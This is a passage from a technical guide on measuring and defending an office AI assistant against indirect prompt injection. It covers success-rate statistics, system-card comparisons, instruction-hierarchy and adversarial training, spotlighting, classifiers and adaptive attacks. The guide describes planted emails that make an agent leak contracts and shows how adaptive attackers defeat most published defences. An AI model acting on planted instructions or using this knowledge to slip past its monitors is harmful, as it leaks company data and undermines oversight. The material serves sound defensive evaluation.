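| Model, including a vendor's update | The whole suite, with the ordinary tasks | Every cell of the source-by-sink table |
| System prompt | The whole suite, with the ordinary tasks | The highest-ranked cells |
| Tool added or altered | Tests that use the tool, and its path checks | Every source combined with that tool |
| Permission widened | Tests of any file or action it opens up | Goals that were impossible before |
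| Filter or egress control | Path checks, attacks with the control on and off, and the ordinary tasks | Attacks written with knowledge of the control |
| No known change for a month | A sample from each cell | Techniques published since the last search |

Changing the model takes the most work because it can affect every result. Zhu and Yang found that switching model families did not remove the risk, and that some weaker agents looked safe partly because they were bad at completing tasks. If a new model leaks fewer contracts but also answers fewer suppliers correctly, the team can't yet call it more secure.

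Even a small edit to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company gives the model, can affect unrelated behaviour. For example, a new line telling the assistant to "act on requests promptly" might make it more willing to obey a planted email. With new tools and permissions, the danger more often comes from how they combine with what the assistant could already access. An assistant that gains access to the payroll folder needs tests in which an attacker tries to reach the new files through an existing source, such as incoming mail.

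The team runs the tests monthly because a vendor can change a hosted product without telling its customers. Each run also lets the team try attacks that researchers have published since the last search.

Because results vary from run to run, the team has to repeat each test. Suppose a stored email attack works 10% of the time, so a single run misses it 90% of the time. If the runs are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, for ten runs and about 4% for thirty. Thirty runs are sensible for the highest-ranked cells, while ten might be enough for the others if the team accepts that it will miss more attacks.

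Running each of 60 tests 30 times takes 1,800 runs, but a program can do many of them at once. Repeating tests also prevents false alarms. If an attack succeeds once after an update, the team should run the same test many times on both the old and new versions before blaming the update.

The harness has to reset the mailbox, files and stored memory between runs. Otherwise an instruction the assistant saved in one run could cause a leak in the next, and the team would count one successful attack as two.

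## Measuring success rates and deciding whether to release

Suppose the office assistant's team runs its 60 stored tests 30 times each, and in 18 of the 1,800 runs the test contract arrives in the outside mailbox. The team can accurately report that attacks succeeded 1% of the time. But if all 18 successes came from the same planted email, that email worked in 60% of its runs and the other 59 never worked. The 1% figure alone would make the risk sound small and spread across the product, when an attacker could already exploit this one weakness.

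### Three success rates

"Attack success rate" can mean any of three things:

- The rate per attempt is the number of successful attempts divided by the number of attempts.
- The rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. A scenario is one combination of a user's request, a place for the planted text and a goal for the attacker.
- The rate within k attempts is the chance that an attacker who gets k tries at a scenario succeeds at least once, averaged over the scenarios.

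In the example, the success rate is 1% per attempt and 1.7% (one in 60) per scenario. The per-scenario rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one of 30 attempts succeeded. It means little without the number of attempts, because more attempts can only raise it.

These rates can differ greatly. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, 0.5% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in about a third of the 37 scenarios that counted. Dziemian and colleagues recorded roughly 500 attempts per model in each scenario, assuming participants spread their effort evenly. If each attempt had independently had a 0.5% chance of success, at least one would have succeeded in about nine in ten scenarios. The model must therefore have been much weaker in some scenarios than in others.

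The team also has to decide what counts as an attempt. In the Arena, 3.2% of all attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8% of the 67,634 attacks that participants submitted for judging. Dziemian and colleagues report the rate over all attempts, which is closer to what an attacker experiences.

Runs in which the agent never reads the planted text cause a similar problem. If the office assistant doesn't open the email, the attack fails, but the model hasn't resisted anything. Anthropic chose the environments for its browser test so that the agent always sees the attack. A team that can't arrange this should use the traces to separately count the runs in which the agent saw the attack.

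### When the formula for repeated attempts misleads

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. With p = 1% and k = 15, that chance is 14%.

Suppose the agent always fails in one scenario out of a hundred and never fails in the other 99. The average attack success rate is still 1% per attempt, but the rate within 15 attempts is also 1%, because repeated attempts only break the same scenario again. The formula overestimates this rate by a factor of 14 because it assumes that every scenario has the same 1% chance of failure on each attempt.

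Published results for four models show that real agents fall between these two cases. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates from a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. VentureBeat reports the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, and Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 contains the remaining results.

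| Test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan's newer benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's newer benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
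| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14) |

The formula's estimate is too high in every row, and the error usually grows with the number of attempts. This happens because the attacker has already broken most of the easy scenarios after a few tries, so further tries mostly go into the hard ones. If every scenario has its own fixed success rate, applying the formula to the average rate never gives an estimate that is too low.

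The formula can underestimate the success rate within k attempts if the attacker learns. Someone who reads the assistant's automatic reply and rewrites the email is more likely to succeed on the tenth try than on the first. The formula therefore gives an upper bound only for an attacker who keeps sending the same kind of text. It is better to measure the rate within k attempts directly, with a k that fits the source. For example, k might be 100 for incoming mail and three for a supplier editing a contract.

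The last row shows why the team should always look at the individual scenarios. Claude Opus 5 failed in about 15 of 2,800 attempts, all in the same scenario, where attacks worked 7.5% of the time. Whether a company should worry depends almost entirely on what the attacker gained in that scenario.

### What zero successes prove

Anthropic also ran Claude Opus 5 through 129 browser scenarios with auto mode on. Auto mode combines a check on incoming content with a check on the agent's actions. Attackers had ten tries at each scenario, and none succeeded. A test of 129 scenarios is not enough to support The Decoder's headline about the result, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

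A clean test, in which no attack succeeds, puts an upper limit on the true success rate but doesn't show that it is zero. If attackers could break a share p of all such scenarios, the chance of drawing 129 that they couldn't break would be (1 − p)<sup>129</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 2.3%, so the 95% upper bound is 2.3%. For any clean test, this bound is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

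Ten attempts at the same scenario are not independent evidence, because an agent that detects a fake invoice the first time will probably detect it the next nine times too. Calculating the bound from all 1,290 attempts would therefore make it too low, at about 0.23%.

Even the 2.3% holds only if the 129 scenarios are a fair sample of what the agent will meet. Anthropic kept the scenarios out of training and used attacks by professional red-teamers, which makes the test harder than ordinary browsing. But the test cannot include attacks that people have yet to invent, and no formula can correct for their absence.

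The result also applies to the product as a whole, including its safeguards. With the safeguards off, attacks on the same model succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios. Claude Cowork, the Anthropic product used in the test, always runs with at least some safeguards. A company that builds its own office assistant on Claude Opus 5 and adds no protections should use 11 of 129 as its starting estimate.

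Small tests leave much more uncertainty. One failure in 14 scenarios has a 95% upper bound of about 30%. VentureBeat reported attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 of 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them after 200 attempts. These rates match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, in which case the drop of 21 percentage points would come from three scenarios.

Chance can make a safeguard look harmful. In Anthropic's coding test, adding probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions cut the attack success rate against Claude Mythos 5 from 0.45% to 0.41% of attempts, or about three fewer successes in 8,000. Yet the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. That increase was probably due to chance, because when successes are this rare, one lucky attempt can change whether a scenario counts as broken.

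The same arithmetic applies to the regression suite. The team would need about 300 clean runs of one stored email, instead of 30, to get the upper bound on its success rate below 1%.

### Deciding whether an attack worked

All these calculations assume that the team knows which runs were successes. For data theft, the team can usually tell by using the program that searches for the canary. The program's mistakes tend to be simple, such as missing a contract that the assistant has translated or encoded, or counting a canary that a tester sent by hand while setting up the run.

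Teams often use a second language model, with written criteria and a pass mark, to judge outcomes that depend on meaning, such as whether a summary misleads the employee. Dziemian and colleagues based the Arena's pass mark of 7 out of 10 on experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on the Arena's own data. A team that borrows a pass mark can rescore its results at 5 and at 9 to check whether the ranking of two models depends on the judge's pass mark.

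A model judge may have to read the attacker's text, so planted instructions that fool the assistant could also fool the judge into recording the attack as a failure. Giving the judge only the assistant's final answer and the correct facts reduces this risk, although the answer may still quote the attack.

Because successful attacks are rare, even a good judge can badly distort the success rate. Suppose 5 attacks in 1,000 succeed, and the judge wrongly marks 1% of the failed attacks as successes. That adds about 10 false successes, so the team reports 1.5% when the true rate is 0.5%. Somebody can fix this error by reading the 15 flagged traces, which takes an afternoon at most.

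Missed successes are more of a problem, since they could be anywhere among the other 985 runs. If a reviewer reads 300 of those and finds none, the upper bound on the proportion of runs with a missed success is still about 1%. That means there could be about ten missed attacks, twice as many as the five the team knows about. A program should therefore check every run for leaks where possible, with model judges assessing the outcomes it can't.

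### Counting the work the agent stops doing

Besides the attack success rate, the team needs to measure at least two more rates on the same version of the product: how often the assistant completes ordinary tasks when there is no attack, and how often it stops or refuses when nothing is wrong. It also helps to measure how often the assistant finishes the employee's task while ignoring a planted instruction, since that is the outcome the employee wants.

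Anthropic's tests of coding agents give some idea of the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and helping with legitimate ones, although the harmful requests came from users, not injections. The company gave each model 61 requests that its policy forbids and 61 that it permits, ten times each. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 92.37% of the forbidden requests and helped with 91.55% of the permitted ones. Claude Opus 5 refused slightly fewer of the forbidden requests (89.00%) but helped with more of the permitted ones (99.82%).

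Claude Sonnet 5 also did best in the browser injection test without safeguards, where attacks against it succeeded in 0.93% of attempts. But it failed to help with about one in twelve legitimate security requests, so a buyer has to look at both results. Because they come from separate tests, they don't prove that the model's caution makes it resistant to injection.

If a large company's assistants read 200,000 documents a day and wrongly stop at one in a thousand, employees will face 200 false alarms a day, and most employees will soon click through without reading them. Anthropic's injection tables for Claude Opus 5 give attack success rates with auto mode on, but not how often auto mode blocks legitimate actions, so a customer would have to measure that on its own work.

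### Reading the system cards side by side

Developers report their tests of a new model in a system card. The card for Claude Opus 5 is detailed enough to show what a usable prompt injection figure looks like. All the Claude results below use extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons before it acts.

| Model | Surface | Scenarios and attempts | Added safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
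| Claude Opus 5 | Coding | 40, with 200 attempts each | None | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5 | Coding | 40, with 200 attempts each | Probes | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5 | Computer use | 14, with 200 attempts each | None | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario |
| Claude Opus 5 | Computer use | 14, with 200 attempts each | Probes | 0.25% of attempts, 1 scenario |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | 129, with 10 attempts each | None | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios |
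| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | 129, with 10 attempts each | Auto mode | No successes |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark (tools, coding and computer use) | 28, with up to 15 attempts | None | 0.2% at one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark (tools, coding and computer use) | 28, with up to 15 attempts | Unknown | 3.1% at one attempt, 20.0% within 15 |

Comparing the same surface with and without safeguards is reasonable because the scenarios and budgets match. Comparing different surfaces is much riskier because attackers had 20 times as many tries at each coding scenario as at each browser scenario. They broke 33% of the coding scenarios and 9% of the browser scenarios, but the browser was the weaker surface per attempt. The difference was extreme for Claude Mythos 5, with 0.45% of attempts succeeding in coding and 29.7% in the browser.

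The attacker's preparation also differed. For the coding test, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that had refined its attacks on the same scenarios against earlier models. For computer use, Shade refined its attacks directly on the test cases. Anthropic calls this set-up deliberately permissive, because a real attacker rarely knows the target and risks detection with each try.

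#### Comparing rival companies

On the Gray Swan benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts was ten times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Claude Opus 5. Attack success rates were higher for the less capable versions of GPT-5.6, at 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna, so a company that sends simple requests to a smaller model may also be sending malicious emails to a model that is easier to attack. Muse Spark was the most resistant model from outside Anthropic, at 16.5%.

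As in the earlier contest with Claude Sonnet 5, only the rival models may have had extra safeguards, and any effect of these should favour the rivals. But the benchmark includes attacks written against Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was a target in the competition that supplied them, and Anthropic warns that Gemini's result isn't directly comparable.

OpenAI's own results for GPT-5.6 look much better, since the model resisted every human attack that Wallace and colleagues replayed from the Arena. Both findings can be true because replaying the older attacks is an easier test. Gray Swan's newer benchmark uses different scenarios, and its 1,130 attacks had already worked well across several models.

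Even two tests from the same company can produce different failure rates for the same model. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 0.5% of attempts in the Arena and 4.7% in the Gray Swan benchmark that The Decoder described. The Arena's rate includes beginners' attempts and in most cases counts only concealed attacks, while the benchmark used only strong attacks.

#### Comparing a model with its predecessor

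According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment succeeded in 0% of 200 attempts in February 2026. Five months later, the rate for Claude Opus 5 was 0.56%. Shade learns from earlier models and may have improved in the meantime, so the higher rate doesn't mean that the newer model is weaker. The fair comparison is with Claude Opus 4.8, which had a rate of 7.03% on the same test in the same card.

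Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection", and in the system card Anthropic reports similar or better results on every injection test it includes. However, the card also describes a case in which the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies this case as text that staff paste in themselves. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists the same problem among those developers may see and tells them to mark pasted text in user messages.

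This exception matters for the office assistant because an employee might paste a supplier's email into the chat window and ask for a reply. Any instructions in it were written by the supplier, but they arrive under the user's label, so the model gives them more weight than it gives a web page. The assistant's table needs a separate row for pasted text, since none of its three sources covers this case. Without that row, a team could test every cell, see an improvement after the upgrade, and miss the one case that got worse.

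The upgrade also changes the settings for companies that ran Claude Opus 5 with thinking off, because Claude Opus 5.5 always thinks before it answers. Thinking can greatly raise or lower the injection rate. It cut the rate for Claude Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding, but raised it in the browser. Those companies have no comparable figure, so they need to rerun their own tests.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two November releases are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. An injection test of the bare model should therefore apply to both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews the system card, including its section on prompt injection. A company choosing between Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 should fill in the table's columns for those exact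 models rather than borrow a predecessor's numbers. It also shouldn't assume that the most capable model is the most resistant, because Claude Mythos 5 was more capable overall than Claude Sonnet 5 but far less resistant in the browser without safeguards.

#### Changing one thing at a time

The surest way to compare models is to test them in the company's own product. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents an "adaptive", "isolated-variable" method for this kind of measurement, drawn from a study of 14 models. Isolating a variable means changing one thing and holding everything else fixed. The office assistant's team would run two models in the same harness, with the same mailbox, tools and safeguards, then keep one model and test it with the injection classifier on and off.

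Adaptive attacks make it harder to compare two models. If the attacker revises each email to suit the model being tested, the models no longer face the same text, but sending both the same text favours whichever model it wasn't written for. A practical answer is to hold the attacker's resources fixed instead of the text, so that each model faces the same attacker, with the same number of tries and the same feedback after each one.

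### From a success rate to a yearly number

The number of successful attacks per year is more useful to a manager deciding whether to release a product than a success rate of 2%, which isn't enough to decide on. The team can estimate the yearly number from three inputs. The values here are assumptions for a large company.

| Input | Assumed value | Where a better value would come from |
|---|---|---|
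| Documents the assistants read | 200,000 a day | The harness's own records |
| Share that are hostile | 1 in 100,000 | Monitoring after release |
| Success rate per hostile document | 2% | The red team's tests |

The assistants would meet two hostile documents a day, or 730 a year, and 2% of those is about 15 compromises a year.

The third input should be the success rate per attempt. An attacker who sends 50 emails has already added 50 documents to the count, so using the success rate within 50 attempts would count those repeated attempts twice.

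The second input, the share of documents that are hostile, is by far the weakest. Google's search of the web gave no count of malicious pages and didn't cover private mail. The estimate is 146 compromises a year if one document in 10,000 is hostile, and about 1.5 if one in a million is. The company should consider this whole range when deciding whether to release the agent. If it would release at 1.5 but not at 146, it needs better data or a design whose safety doesn't depend on how many documents are hostile.

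Successful attacks may average 15 a year, but they also probably won't be evenly spread, because attackers often send the same text to many people. If one email works against the assistant, it may work in hundreds of mailboxes on the same morning, after several years with no successful attacks.

A perfect test score doesn't reduce the estimate to zero. The upper bound for 0 of 129 was 2.3%, and 2.3% of 730 is about 17. That estimate is pessimistic because most hostile documents will be cruder than a professional's attack and the bound is for ten tries per scenario. But the team can't rule it out from the test alone.

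### Severity, reversibility and the decision

Fifteen false summaries and fifteen stolen contracts are very different problems, so the team should split the estimate by outcome and ask which outcomes the company could undo. The split below is invented for illustration.

| Outcome | Expected per year | Can the company undo it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee gets a false answer | 9 | Usually, if someone notices before acting on it | Release, with a link to the original document beside each answer |
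| A colleague gets a phishing message | 4 | Partly, since the company can delete the message but someone may have clicked | Release to a small group first |
| A contract reaches an outsider | 2 | No | Hold back outside messages and web requests until a control outside the model limits them |

Whether the company can reverse the harm matters more than how many attacks succeed. A price list leaked to a competitor is worse than a wrong payment date, because the company can correct the date when the supplier complains but can't undo the leak.

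Testing the model will rarely give enough assurance against an outcome that nobody can undo. Suppose the company would accept one leaked contract in ten years. With 730 hostile documents a year, fewer than about 1 in 7,300 would have to cause a leak. To support that rate with a test that produced no leaks, the team would need almost 22,000 independent trials that fairly represented future attacks, and it has no way to get them. A rule that blocks messages to unapproved addresses is much easier to check, using a scripted model and a canary.

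For the other outcomes, a numerical threshold is workable if the team follows a few rules. The team should record the threshold before testing, along with the scenarios, number of attempts and active safeguards. Otherwise, it will be strongly tempted to drop an awkward scenario or rerun a failed test until it passes. The upper bound on the attack success rate should be below the threshold, because a small test can produce a low rate by luck. The team should also set a minimum for ordinary tasks, such as completing at least 95% of them, so that nobody meets the security target by making the assistant useless.

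One successful attack may still be enough to stop a release if it causes severe harm and is easy to repeat. In the 1,800-run example, the overall attack success rate of 1% could meet a release limit of 2%, but an email that steals the contract 60% of the time should block the release until the team has closed that attack path.

A limited release reduces the harm while the team learns more. If the assistant goes to a typical 1% of the staff, it will read about 2,000 documents a day, including about seven hostile ones a year. The expected number of compromises falls from 15 a year to 0.15. But a quiet first month is almost no evidence of security, because the assistant probably won't have read a single hostile document. The pilot is a good way to measure false alarms and unfinished tasks. To find out how the released version responds to attacks, the team should keep planting its own test emails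 during the pilot, in accounts that hold only invented data.

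## Training resistance and filtering what the agent reads

Instructions hidden in web pages hijacked Claude Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of attempts when the model had no added protection and in 0.5% when Anthropic's safeguards were on, according to Anthropic's May 2026 system card. A company that runs an agent can lower its own rate by choosing a model trained to resist planted text and by adding software that screens what the model reads and does.

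### How much the safeguards helped Claude Opus 4.8

The browser test used 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of training. A program checked whether each attack worked, and Anthropic counted only the attempts in which the model viewed the planted text. The safeguards included probes, which are small detectors that check the model's internal activity for signs of an injection. The table shows the results with extended thinking on.

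| Surface | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, without and with safeguards | Scenarios broken, without and with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 10 | 31.5%, 0.5% | 81, 5 (of 129) |
| Coding | 200 | 7.03%, 2.09% | 23, 15 (of 40) |
| Computer use | 200 | 7.14%, 5.11% | 7, 8 (of 14) |

The safeguards cut successful attempts by a factor of about 60 in the browser, but by less than a third in computer use. The extra broken scenario in computer use is probably due to chance, since it comes from a single success in 200 attempts. A company whose agent clicks through desktop programs can't assume the safeguards will work as well as they did in the browser.

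The 0.5% figure may also understate how often a determined attacker would succeed. Professional red-teamers developed the browser attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reused them on Opus 4.8 without tuning them to the newer model.

The model that best resists prompt injection without safeguards may not be the safest once they are added. Attacks on Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in only 5.9% of browser attempts without safeguards. Adding safeguards lowered the rate to 2.4%, but that was still several times the rate for Opus 4.8 with safeguards.

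### Training a model to rank its instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. Operating systems solved that problem with levels of access, and the paper proposes training models to follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give OpenAI's current order as system, developer, user, tool, and define the rule exactly. Let B<sub>0</sub> be the set of all possible responses, and let C<sub>i</sub> be the responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, counting down from the most trusted. Then:

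- B<sub>i</sub> = B<sub>i−1</sub> ∩ C<sub>i</sub>, if at least one response is in both sets;
- B<sub>i</sub> = B<sub>i−1</sub>, if none is.

Suppose the office assistant's company forbids sending contracts to outsiders, and a supplier's email asks for one. The model can't obey both, so it should ignore the email's instruction.

However, the formula only settles conflicts between instructions. If the email asks the assistant to copy its reply to a second address, and neither the company nor the employee has mentioned other recipients, the request conflicts with no higher-priority instruction, so the formula allows it. A well-trained model might still refuse, but the company can create a conflict by adding a standing rule that the assistant must never choose recipients based on outside text.

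To train the ranking, Guo and colleagues built tasks with three parts: a high-priority instruction, such as never revealing a PIN; a blank for the attacker's message; and a short program that scores the response. An attacker model without safety training fills in the blank, testing drafts on the current version of the target model and revising them. Reinforcement learning then rewards the target model for following the high-priority instruction. Some tasks contain harmless requests that only look forbidden, and the target model fails these if it refuses.

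In a test of the method on GPT-5 Mini, 127 paid red-teamers could revise their attacks and usually competed for a $510 bounty. They succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. The rate fell to 7.1% when a second copy of the trained model also checked each response. Most of these tasks involved secrets or restrictions such as passwords and banned words, so the results are only indirect evidence about document theft. On a fixed set of injection attacks against agents, the share the model resisted rose from 44% to 100%.

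This kind of training adds no delay when the agent runs, but it can make the model slightly worse at other work. The trained model's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, down from 71%, and a user preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Refusals depended heavily on the harmless look-alike tasks. Without them, a measure of helpfulness on sensitive requests dropped from 0.77 to 0.61.

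The ranking works only if the labels are right. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training makes the model give more weight to any text the harness labels as privileged. A harness that files a web page under the developer's role therefore strengthens any attack in that page. Ye and colleagues found that models judge who is speaking partly by how a passage sounds, so even correct labels can fail.

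The levels are also coarse. A colleague's spreadsheet and a stranger's email both reach the office assistant as tool output, so both get the same rank. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes five levels and reports that no earlier published method trains more than three or four.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training shows the model realistic attacks and rewards it for continuing the user's task. OpenAI does this with GPT-Red, while Anthropic embeds injections in simulated web pages, including some written to look urgent or official.

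Google DeepMind has published one of the fullest accounts. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how they prepared the training data for Gemini 2.5:

1. They generated varied conversations in which an agent uses tools and has access to invented private data.
2. Automated attackers wrote planted text that made the model send the data out.
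3. For each successful attack, they produced a correct response, in which the model ignores the planted text and does what the user asked. A classifier removed any response that still followed the attack.

The developers fine-tuned the model on these examples and added reinforcement learning. They then tested it against three automated attackers, each of which could try out attacks on the new model beforehand. The attackers tried to make the model send out a passport number through either an email tool that had appeared in training or a calendar tool that had not.

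| Automated attacker | Email tool, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 | Calendar tool, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP (readable text) | 99.8%, 53.6% | 100%, 94.6% |
| Actor Critic (readable text) | 66.2%, 40.8% | 96.8%, 59.6% |
| Beam Search (random tokens) | 74.8%, 4.2% | 98.6%, 0% |

Shi and colleagues put the average reduction in attack success at about 47%, meaning 47 percentage points, from 89% to 42%. The average overstates the protection, because a real attacker would use whichever method works best, and the best method against the calendar tool still succeeded 94.6% of the time. The two models also differ in more than this training. The developers suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability made it easier to attack with readable text, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow planted ones better.

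Shi and colleagues saw no noticeable loss in ordinary ability, so the main burden is on the developer, who has to keep generating attacks. They used the same three kinds of attacker for training and testing, so how well the method works against attacks unlike those in the training data is unknown, and they call any protection against unknown kinds "unquantifiable".

### Marking text from outside

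A company that can't train its model can still have the harness mark untrusted text. In a technique called spotlighting, the harness inserts special markers throughout a retrieved document and tells the model not to trust instructions between them. Microsoft uses spotlighting in its products, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

Marking adds a few tokens but no model calls. It can make the agent ignore instructions that the employee wanted it to follow, such as the notes at the top of a form. Marking also requires the harness to track where the text came from, which it may be unable to do if an employee pastes a supplier's email into the chat.

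Like role labels, the markers are just text in the prompt, so they don't block anything. In Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini 2.0, spotlighting helped only marginally, even against attacks that weren't adapted to it.

A plain warning not to reveal the user's private information, which the harness added after the retrieved text, worked much better. A similar explanation placed before the retrieved text did little, so a team writing its own warning should try putting it at the end of the prompt. But the warning would also interfere when an employee wants the assistant to send private information to someone, which is a large part of an office assistant's job.

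### Classifiers on incoming text and outgoing actions

An injection classifier scores each document, web page or tool result. If the score passes a threshold, the harness can remove the text, warn the model or stop the task. Anthropic scans all untrusted content that enters its browser agent's context, including images, and changes how Claude behaves after a detection.

Classifiers vary a lot in quality. In late 2025, Anthropic tested its browser extension with an attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts per environment. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with the model alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The original safeguards barely reduced the success rate, and a company would not have discovered this by checking that they were switched on.

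False alarms are a serious problem because hostile documents are rare. Shi and colleagues tested a simple filter that flags improbable sequences of words, set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless text. The best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. At that setting, a company whose assistants read 200,000 documents a day, perhaps two of them hostile, would get about 2,000 false alarms.

A second kind of classifier checks the tool call the agent is about to make. Google DeepMind's version receives the user's request and the model's response, but not the retrieved text, so a planted instruction can't reach the classifier directly. It flags a response that doesn't make sense given the request, such as when the user asked for a summary of the inbox and the agent tries to send a contract to a stranger.

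A harmful action is much harder to spot when it resembles the task. If the employee asked the assistant to send a supplier some figures, a reply with the wrong spreadsheet attached looks normal. A broad request such as "deal with my inbox" makes almost any action plausible.

An action check has to finish before the action runs, so a check that takes 0.3 seconds adds a minute to a task with 200 tool calls. The team can save time and reduce false alarms by checking only calls that send or change something, since an office assistant reads far more documents than it sends messages. Probes should be quicker than a separate model because they reuse computation the main model has already done, but only someone with access to the main model's internals can build them.

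Auto mode, which Anthropic has made the default in its coding agent Claude Code, pairs the two kinds of check.

### Why the tester has to know about the defence

A fixed set of attacks can miss weaknesses that an attacker who adapts to the defence would find. Google DeepMind first tested Gemini 2.5 by replaying 1,799 prompts containing attacks it had built against Gemini 2.0. The success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one. The developers write that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had stopped there. The 94.6% result came from an attacker that could practise on Gemini 2.5 itself.

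Nasr and colleagues made the same point across 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Under adaptive attack, the rate rose above 90% for most of them, and every kind of defence they tried had failures:

- Spotlighting let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, but more than 95% of the adaptive ones.
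- A model trained to resist injection went from 2% to 96%.
- Three of the four input classifiers failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time.

Another defence runs the model a second time on a different request and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. In testing, attackers succeeded 76% of the time when they knew nothing about this defence and 95% of the time when they knew how it worked, so hiding the design would have given little protection.

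Fixed attacks are still useful alongside adaptive ones. Shi and colleagues compared the two in 24 combinations of attack and defence, and the fixed attack did better in eight of them. They suspect that a defence can confuse the attacker's search without protecting the model. A team should run its stored attacks first, then give a person or an automated attacker a description of the defence and a set number of tries against it.

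### Later models and layered defences

Developers can reply to Nasr and colleagues that newer models resist far more attacks, and that products now combine several defences, so an attacker has to work harder.

There is good evidence that models have become more resistant to prompt injection. On Gray Swan's benchmark, The Decoder reports that the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, released two months later. In September 2026, Anthropic reported 1.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, and 0.1% for a single attempt. That test covered 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and ran without injection-specific safeguards. Other filters redirected 23% of the runs to Opus 4.8, with no visible effect on the success rate.

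But these attacks came from competitions against other models, so nobody had adapted them to Fable 5.1. The benchmark had also grown by nine scenarios and 670 attacks since July, and on the larger version Opus 5's rate was 4.8% instead of 2.0%. A low score may partly reflect the age of the attacks. Progress also varies between developers. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

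The best evidence on layering defenses comes from tests in which the attacker could adapt. On the calendar task, the TAP attacker's success rate was 10.8% against Gemini 2.0 with the warning alone, 94.6% against Gemini 2.5 with adversarial training alone, and 6.2% with both. The warning clearly accounted for most of the reduction. Shi and colleagues caution that the warning may be overfitted to their simple test, in which the attacker needed only one extra tool call.

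Guo and colleagues' red-teamers also succeeded less often, with their success rate per attempt falling from 1.5% against the original model to 0.4% after training and 0.2% with the second check added. If every attempt had the same chance, an attacker would need about 67 attempts on average to succeed against the original model and 500 against the model with both protections. Sending extra attempts by email takes little effort, but it gives the company more chances to notice the attack.

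Adding layers doesn't always help, though. Guo and colleagues tried several other additions, such as repeating the important instructions at the end of the prompt. Some helped the original model but made the trained one less robust and less capable.

Two layers of defense help most when they fail on different attacks. If a classifier on incoming text and a check on outgoing actions each miss 10% of attacks, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% get past both. If they miss the same attacks, the figure stays near 10%. Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of several detectors, which suggests that stacking similar text classifiers adds little. Anthropic's pairing is more promising because its two parts check different things, but an attacker who knows about both will look for an action that neither flags.

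Nasr and colleagues' results show that a near-zero success rate for known attacks is no reason to trust a defence with something valuable. They don't show that these defences are useless in practice. The researchers tested whether each published defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. They tested each one in isolation, gave attackers a lot of computing power, and sometimes let them see a classifier's confidence score. They say that classifiers are still useful against unsophisticated attackers.

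The developers' results justify buying a more resistant model and turning on its safeguards, but not giving the office assistant free access to contracts and outside email. Even if only 0.5% of attempts succeed, that is far too many when an attacker can send thousands of messages and the company can't take back a leaked contract. Whether to grant that access depends on the limits enforced outside the model.

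## Limiting what the agent can reach, do and send

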